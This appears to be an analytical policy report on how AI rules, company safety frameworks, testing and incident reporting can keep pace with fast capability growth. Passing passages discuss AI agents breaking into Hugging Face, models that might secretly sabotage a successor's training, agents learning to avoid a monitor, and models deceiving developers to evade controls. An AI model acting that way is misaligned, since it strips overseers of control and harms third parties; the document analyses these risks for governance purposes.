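Of the five reviews after 1979, only the one that ended in 1997 took less than five years. The 2020 decision missed the deadline by about two months, and the other three missed it by years. Three of the five reviews made the standard stricter, and the other two left it unchanged.

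Results for other pollutants vary. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not complete another review until 2008, about 25 years late, when it cut the limit by 90%. It has reviewed the health limits for carbon monoxide several times and left them at their 1971 levels. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the old limits may still be right.

The deadline did help, because it allowed people to sue. Health and environmental groups took the EPA to court over late reviews, and judges set dates for several of the decisions, including the 2015 one on ozone. A duty to act "when necessary" is much harder to enforce, because nobody can point to a missed date. The EU's General Court likewise ruled in 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, that the Commission had broken the law by missing a December 2013 deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The AI Act sets no such deadline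 for the compute threshold.

The ozone reviews also show how a schedule can become a reason for delay. In 2008, the EPA's scientific advisers recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but the agency chose 0.075. President Barack Obama's administration proposed lowering the limit to the advisers' range, but he stopped the change in 2011, partly to limit the burden on the economy and partly because the next review was due in 2013 anyway. The EPA finished that review in 2015.

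A late review probably does more damage in AI policy than in ozone regulation. A given concentration of ozone was as harmful in 2015 as in 2008, so old studies remained useful even as scientists learned more about the harm. A 2008 study of AI capabilities would have been useless by 2015, and one from early 2025 was a poor guide by the end of 2026.

### How often to review

The age of the evidence behind a decision depends on how old the evidence was when the report came out and how long ago that was. Suppose a report comes out every *T* months and its evidence is already *a* months old on publication. The evidence behind a decision then ranges from *a* months old on publication day to *a* + *T* months old just before the next report. If decisions are spread evenly over time, the average age is *a* + *T*/2 months.

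| Months between reviews | Age of evidence at publication | Oldest evidence in use | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 months | 66 months | 36 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |

If officials review policy once a year using evidence that is already six months old, they may be relying on evidence 18 months old by the next review. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in that time.

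Preparing a yearly report three months faster lowers the average age of its evidence as much as publishing twice as often, without requiring a second report. Publishing twice as often gives a lower maximum age, 12 months instead of 15, which matters if the most important decision comes just before a new report. The UN panel's preliminary report shows that faster preparation is possible. It appeared on July 1, 2026, with benchmark scores only about two months old. Those scores will be about a year old when the next annual report arrives, around May 2027, which is well short of 18 months but still a long time in AI.

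If a rule has to change as well, the legal procedure adds to the delay. The EU's objection period lasts three to six months. If a yearly review uses six-month-old evidence, that evidence will be nine to twelve months old when the new rule takes effect, and 21 to 24 months old just before the next revision replaces it. These figures exclude the time the Commission needs to draft the act and consult experts.

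More frequent reviews would reduce these ages, but a threshold that moved every quarter could bring a model under new duties halfway through its training. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting training runs that have already begun, although the new threshold then takes longer to have any effect.

Reviews also take up experts' time. Many of the experts who contribute to the *International AI Safety Report* also do the research it summarises. A full edition every three months would leave them less time to produce new evidence. The Key Updates are a sensible compromise, since they refresh the parts that change fastest and leave the rest for the annual edition.

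Lobbying may be the most serious drawback, because each review is another chance to weaken a rule. Large companies can afford to take part every time, but small firms and charities often can't. The risk is greatest when legislators have to reopen a whole law. The EU's 2026 amendment, for example, postponed the rules for high-risk uses. A delegated act that can change only the threshold gives lobbyists much less to bargain over. They would still argue about where to set it, and companies just above the current threshold would benefit from a higher one.

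These drawbacks come mostly from changing binding rules. Remeasuring AI systems every few months creates little uncertainty for companies, and most new measurements will give no reason to change the law. Governments can therefore update their evidence much more often than their rules. For instance, the EU could publish a quarterly estimate of which models the compute threshold covers and which capable models it misses, and decide once a year whether to change the threshold.

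Short intervals are also easier for an organisation that reviews only its own use of AI. A tax office that finds a problem, for example, can change its own instructions at once. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses, changes to the models and how much the AI does without supervision. Xavier drew this framework from existing literature and has not tested it in practice.

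### Forecasts between reviews

Forecasts can help fill the months between reviews, especially if they are cheap enough to repeat every week. Surveys of people are often too slow for this. In spring 2026, METR published a result that made part of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey out of date while the survey was still open. An AI forecasting system could have updated its forecast the same day.

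AI systems may now forecast accurately enough to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

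"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The institute tested whether chance could explain the remaining gap in accuracy. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 16% and 14%. These figures are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they are not strong evidence for it.

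The benchmark has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about published statistics such as share prices, where AI has the advantage of looking up a lot of data quickly. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about unusual events. Cassi AI's system was the first named system to also rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, though the margin could be due to chance.

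Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while developers keep improving the AI systems. The institute adjusts for the time gap statistically, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The dispute is therefore partly about an outdated baseline, a problem that also affects many estimates of AI capabilities, although here the outdated measurement is of human forecasters.

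Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, or they may be no better, so we can't tell from the baseline's age which side it favours. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026, which would settle this.

Newer forecasts would not resolve Good Judgment's other objections. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which experiments have found to be more accurate. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also resemble dataset questions.

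Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prediction markets. In an earlier analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. The Financial Times tested another AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it only matched the market, while Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. This evidence covers one topic and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. But copying would be a serious weakness for AI policy, because a system that repeats market prices is of little use on questions nobody is trading, such as whether a new model will help beginners in a laboratory.

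ForecastBench also provides little evidence of how well AI systems predict AI progress. Its dataset questions draw on Wikipedia and on statistics about armed conflict, economics and financial markets, none of which are designed to measure what AI can do. Before relying on automated forecasts of AI capabilities, an agency could run them alongside its own measurements for a year and compare the results. It would also need to consider who built the forecaster, since xAI and Google DeepMind would be predicting the progress of their own products.

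## Reassessment triggered by events

An institution can name events in advance and start a new assessment whenever one occurs, instead of waiting for a review date. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) retested Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the improved results in May, a month after the first ones. Under a yearly schedule, officials could have relied on the first result until April 2027.

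AI companies include triggers for reassessment in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. All twelve also explain how the company may change its framework.

### From trigger to decision

A company must first decide which events will trigger a test. The release of a new model is the obvious choice, but it comes late, because staff may have been using the model internally for months. A jump in training compute can trigger a test while training is still under way, but it misses gains from better tools. A surprising score on a quick automated test can reveal those gains, provided the test measures the right thing. An incident gives evidence from real use, but only after something has gone wrong. A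 company needs several triggers, because each misses cases that another would catch.

The test needs a safety margin, because a model just below a threshold today may be above it before the next test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in training efficiency. If a company tests after every fourfold increase, a model that passes with a sixfold buffer will still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5 at the next test.

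Such a buffer runs out sooner when progress is faster. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If two years' growth happened in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold and the buffer would last less than five months. A company that tested every six months could then pass the threshold between tests. Its staff would be busiest during this period, but it would need a larger buffer or more frequent tests.

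If a model comes close to the threshold, the company examines it more thoroughly to decide whether it has crossed. The company then adds the required safeguards or stops until they are ready. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause further development or deployment in this situation, or to take other steps such as more precise testing.

The company should then record which version it tested, under what conditions, and how far the result was from the threshold. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the company changed the threshold after seeing the result.

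### How three companies set triggers and margins

The current frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). All three companies roughly follow the sequence above but leave much of it to their own judgement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
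| What starts an assessment | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one; also a full report every three to six months | Release of a frontier model; in August 2026, also early tests of an unreleased one | Regular tests; signs of an exceptional jump in ability |
| Safety margin | No fixed number; for automated research, expected progress counts as well as observed progress | In August 2026, stronger safeguards once it could not rule out the Critical level | Early-warning tests meant to give notice before a model reaches a critical level |
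| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company, with limited outside accountability |

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, however long the model has been in use, so the analysis is delayed if the company is slow or reluctant to decide.

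In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this result and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Acting when a capability level cannot be ruled out creates a safety margin without specifying its size, because the company acts earlier when its tests are less certain, but this depends on the company admitting its uncertainty.

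A rival's release can also weaken OpenAI's limits. Fortune (2025) reported that under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk.

Google DeepMind gave its early-warning tests an "alert threshold" in the February 2025 version of its framework. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside its existing critical levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as an improvement but the new governance section as thin.

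### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and eleven others followed. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

The first major revision of the policy came in October 2024, after a year's experience. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses before the revision. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models materially less safe. The new version extended the time limit between assessments from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how future progress would affect the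 results because, Anthropic explained, nobody could yet predict confidently how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow the recommendations alone. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

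Anthropic's main reason was competition. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on frontier models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor in developing highly capable models. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies of varying caution, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

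Critics object that a threshold doesn't bind a company that can revise it on reaching it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, making future agreements between companies and governments harder. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone involved in it, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

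That defence works better against the charge of bad faith than against the charge that the policy isn't binding. GovAI has a stronger argument. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, because outsiders who trust an empty promise may not look for other protection. Even thezvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance.

### Telling re-basing from moving the line

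Companies need to revise their frameworks. Re-basing means redoing a risk estimate, test or rule to reflect what current systems can do, which can make a rule stricter or looser. It differs from moving the line, which means accepting more danger because the old limit has become inconvenient. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both appear as a new version of the same document.

One way to tell a justified change to a threshold from a lowered standard is to apply the old and new wording to the same models. If the new wording allows something the old wording would have stopped, the company should have evidence that this is less dangerous than it once believed, and that evidence should be good enough to have justified the change when no model was near the threshold. If the company changed the wording because of cost, competition or the difficulty of measurement, it has lowered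 its standard.

By this test, dropping the sixfold buffer moved the line slightly, because not knowing how large a margin should be is usually a reason to widen it. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, having concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not call for them. That conclusion is about danger, so the change counts as re-basing if the evidence supports it.

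A revision in May 2025 is harder to judge. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. The company argued that the main biological threat came from many people getting around a model's restrictions, rather than from an employee stealing the model. That is the right kind of reason, but because the change came so close to the release, an outsider would want someone independent to check it.

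Anthropic justified Version 3.0 by citing its competitors' behaviour, not evidence that its models were safer, so the revision moved the line. The company was open about this, but an honest revision isn't necessarily re-basing. The test can't show that the change was wrong. If pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead, a looser rule could lower the total risk, but that argument needs evidence about competitors.

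### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard a trigger can be to recognise. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers it met if AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely.

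In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but found it increasingly hard to be sure. The company revised the definition in April and again on July 8. The July wording excludes cases where AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

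Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers July 15, a week later, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) report in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

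The gap between a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's wider estimate as about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A company that waited until it was confident that the speed-up had passed two might act long after that had happened.

On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the July revision, so the revision looks more like a clarification than a change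 to the threshold.

Counting expected progress gives the company a margin, because benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic had told investors a week earlier that in the past it had noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a private forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

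Meeting the threshold makes an outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such models, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. In the same month, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard, as Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently hold back without a binding rule, but Anthropic itself decided when to delay and for how long.

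### Safety cases linked to indicators

A safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing. Developers can reduce this risk by linking each claim to something they measure regularly and setting in advance the level at which someone must re-examine the claim.

Suppose a developer argues that a model could not secretly sabotage its successor's training, because people still lead most of the work and would notice. That premise holds only while AI leads less than 50% of the work. Anthropic already measures the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads, which was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% by August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction, with human oversight.

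In August, people still led most of the work. If the share led by AI kept rising in a straight line from 1%, it would reach 50% in nearly six more months. If it rose in a straight line on the log-odds scale, which suits a share that follows an S-shaped curve, it would reach 50% in less than two. A cautious developer would plan for the faster rise.

Say the developer measures the share every month and needs two months to prepare other safeguards. It should then re-examine the claim three months before the share reaches the limit, when the share is about 15%. The share was already well past that level by August, so the developer would need a new argument immediately, perhaps that automated monitoring would catch any sabotage.

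The new argument needs its own indicator, and some indicators are hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's online monitor blocked over 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed, or about one in 47,000. A fall in that rate could mean the agents were behaving better or had learned to avoid the monitor. Planting known bad actions and counting how many the monitor catches would show more clearly which, as long as the agents' real misbehaviour resembles the planted kind.

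### Reports to governments

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly links safety arguments to events. Developers that sign the voluntary code give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example because new tools have changed what the model can do or because of a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months anyway. The fixed interval is useful because a developer may overlook an event or choose to ignore it.

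New York and California use incidents as the trigger. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. A report after three days can warn other companies while an attack is still going on, but its author may not yet know what happened. A report after two weeks should explain more, but it is less useful as a warning. A state could ask for a short notice first and a fuller account later.

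What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a 2026 federal draft. The state definitions in part require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The federal draft required no actual harm but left out deception.

A narrow definition can exclude the events most useful for reassessment. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, although no injuries were reported. Aviation authorities likewise investigate near misses to find wrong assumptions before they lead to a crash.

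### Testing before release

AISI tests models before release by agreement with the companies, so a new model can trigger an independent test only if the developer hands it over. In September 2026, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

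Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among US companies, and in June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which limited the danger from ordinary users. But a second opinion would have been especially valuable because Anthropic itself had concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

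Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. However, OpenAI had given AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Voluntary testing has continued, but AISI can't count on seeing any particular model. If companies withhold the models that would change the government's estimates most, those estimates will look more current than they are.

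### Three federal proposals

US federal law could make such testing compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | Distinctive feature |
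|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

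The FRONTIER Act has already changed a good deal since *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the first version on July 23. That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom praised the July bill for relying on independent verifiers instead of trying to write perfect, permanent rules. The current version has no binding standards, which makes it easier to adapt to new models but exposes the regulator to the objection that critics raise against Anthropic's policy. If the regulator blocked a model, the developer could argue that it had broken no fixed rule.

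The MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, since it would require approval before an advanced model could go on sale. But that approval would come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they could see models earlier without waiting for the developer to report anything.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. At the rate METR estimated in October 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about nineteenfold during those 18 months. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write procedures, but Congress could let it demand existing test results from the first day. The regulator would then not have to write its procedures for models that companies had already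 replaced.

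## Flexible rules, faster institutions or slower AI development

A government that needs three years to act can make only limited use of knowing what AI can do today. Some people therefore want more flexible rules or faster regulators, while others want AI companies to slow down. There is also a case for waiting, because AI's effects may spread much more slowly than its abilities improve.

### Soft law and principles

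Gary Marchant, the law professor who described the widening gap between technology and legal oversight, favours soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts don't enforce directly. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that soft law is easier to try out, change and abandon than statutes, and can apply across borders. He recalls people insisting that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but fifteen years later the United States still had no binding law specific to it.

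Soft law is obviously hard to enforce. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing their commitments. Marchant replies that pressure can come from elsewhere. The top journals require stem cell researchers to show that they follow agreed standards, and most scientists need to publish in those journals. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and courts can hold it liable for the resulting damage.

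Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of the journals. Marchant concedes that guidelines work less well when following them costs a company money, and slowing down or withholding a model can be very expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, mainly because competitors had made no similar promise. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a non-binding commitment at the White House. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* treats that commitment as little better than no regulation. It is too early to know whether the companies will keep to it, but nothing in it would stop them from leaving.

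Lawmakers can keep some of this flexibility and still make the rules binding by putting a general duty in a statute and letting a technical agency fill in the details. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), an opinion article in Colorado Politics, proposes that Congress set lasting principles and the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop the tests. This would help with a problem that Lawfare identifies in many state and federal bills, which define AI as if it were a static technology and may therefore miss future models.

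The drawback of a general duty, as in Bennett Moses's car-safety example, is that companies can learn very little from it about what they have to do. In practice they would follow the agency's guidance, so someone still has to keep that guidance current.

Companies can also satisfy a general duty only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it treats as the real one. A regulator could reject a framework that doesn't match what the company does, but only if the regulator has staff who can recognize the mismatch.

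### Liability

Under liability law, legislators don't have to predict what AI will be able to do in 2029, because a court decides after a particular harm whether the developer must pay for it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, prefers product liability to government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's strict product liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026, require an injured person to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

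Where liability does depend on carelessness, the standard can change without anyone rewriting it. Safeguards that counted as reasonable in 2024 may count as careless in 2026 if better ones have become common. The developer and its insurers, rather than legislators, still have to forecast what a model might do, but the developer at least knows far more about the model than a legislator does.

Liability works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected payout is at most $20 billion, so liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the shortfall, though insurers can go bankrupt too. As the Common Dreams article points out, nobody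 can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe.

Liability can also be hard to prove. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn who carried it out, let alone which model the attacker used. Liability is therefore much better suited to cases where a chatbot gives one patient dangerous advice than to the disasters people fear most from frontier models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants liability as well as regulation. He would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Combining the two is sensible because courts handle harms that have already happened, while regulators try to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay for.

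### Faster institutions

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A legislature can't speed up much, but it can hand urgent decisions to an agency with technical staff, standing access to unreleased models, and the power to change technical rules or block a release. AISI, the UK's testing body, has the staff but no guaranteed access. An agency with both could start testing a model during development.

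The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on private assessors for much of this work. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the Commerce Department would license the assessors. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire them for ongoing assessment. The government could impose emergency restrictions, subject to administrative and court review. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

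Either system could become a bottleneck. In August 2026, Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026)). Even a small shortage of assessors can cause long delays. If they can handle ten models a year and developers submit twelve, the backlog grows by two models a year. After three years, a new model would wait about seven months for its assessment to begin. The remedy is to assess fewer models or hire more assessors, and the July bill would have required a yearly check on whether there were enough assessors.

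A fast agency that can stop a company's work also needs oversight. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can prevent disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Lifland would still give the government the power to stop a company's work, because the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

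Evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that they haven't fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can also depend on the companies for money. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture may do the job honestly, but $200 million a year gives it a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. Developers could instead pay a levy to the regulator, as large ones soon will in New York, and the regulator could choose the evaluators.

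An understaffed agency could use AI to read incident reports, search logs and repeat tests, but the companies it oversees make the best tools. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would keep the agency's work private, though the model would be some months behind the frontier.

### Slower development

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might make capabilities grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

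The best argument for the letter is that these tools will take time to build and may be needed suddenly. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are unsure how serious the danger is but support preparations that would have few downsides if the danger proved small. They also warn that a slowdown would do harm, such as delaying cures for diseases.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies have trouble slowing down alone. Every company might prefer a slower race, but each loses ground if it slows down and the others don't. A law that binds all of them would remove that problem, at least within one country.

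*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law. It would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

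#### What a waiting period buys

If an assessment starts when training ends and takes *A* weeks, a wait of *W* days leaves *W* − 7*A* days to deal with whatever the assessors find.

| Length of assessment | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | Ends 7 days too early | 39 days left | 69 days left |
| 6 weeks | Ends 28 days too early | 18 days left | 48 days left |
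| 9 weeks | Ends 49 days too early | Ends 3 days too early | 27 days left |
| 12 weeks | Ends 70 days too early | Ends 24 days too early | 6 days left |

AISI took about three weeks from its first tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to publishing the results, so a 60-day wait would leave time for a similar assessment and some repairs. It would be too short for an investigation like METR's, which took months to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Anthropic's 14 days would be too short even for AISI's assessment. A law could make the wait last until the assessment was finished, but then a slow assessor could hold up a company indefinitely.

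Extra time seems useful. Anthropic says delaying its next model's training let it move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*). The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway.

A waiting period slows AI progress less than one might expect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These results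 come from the same family of models, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait produced 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting, and their 60-day wait produced 2.1. At the 60-day rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be even longer, since the delay per day of waiting was smaller for the longer wait.

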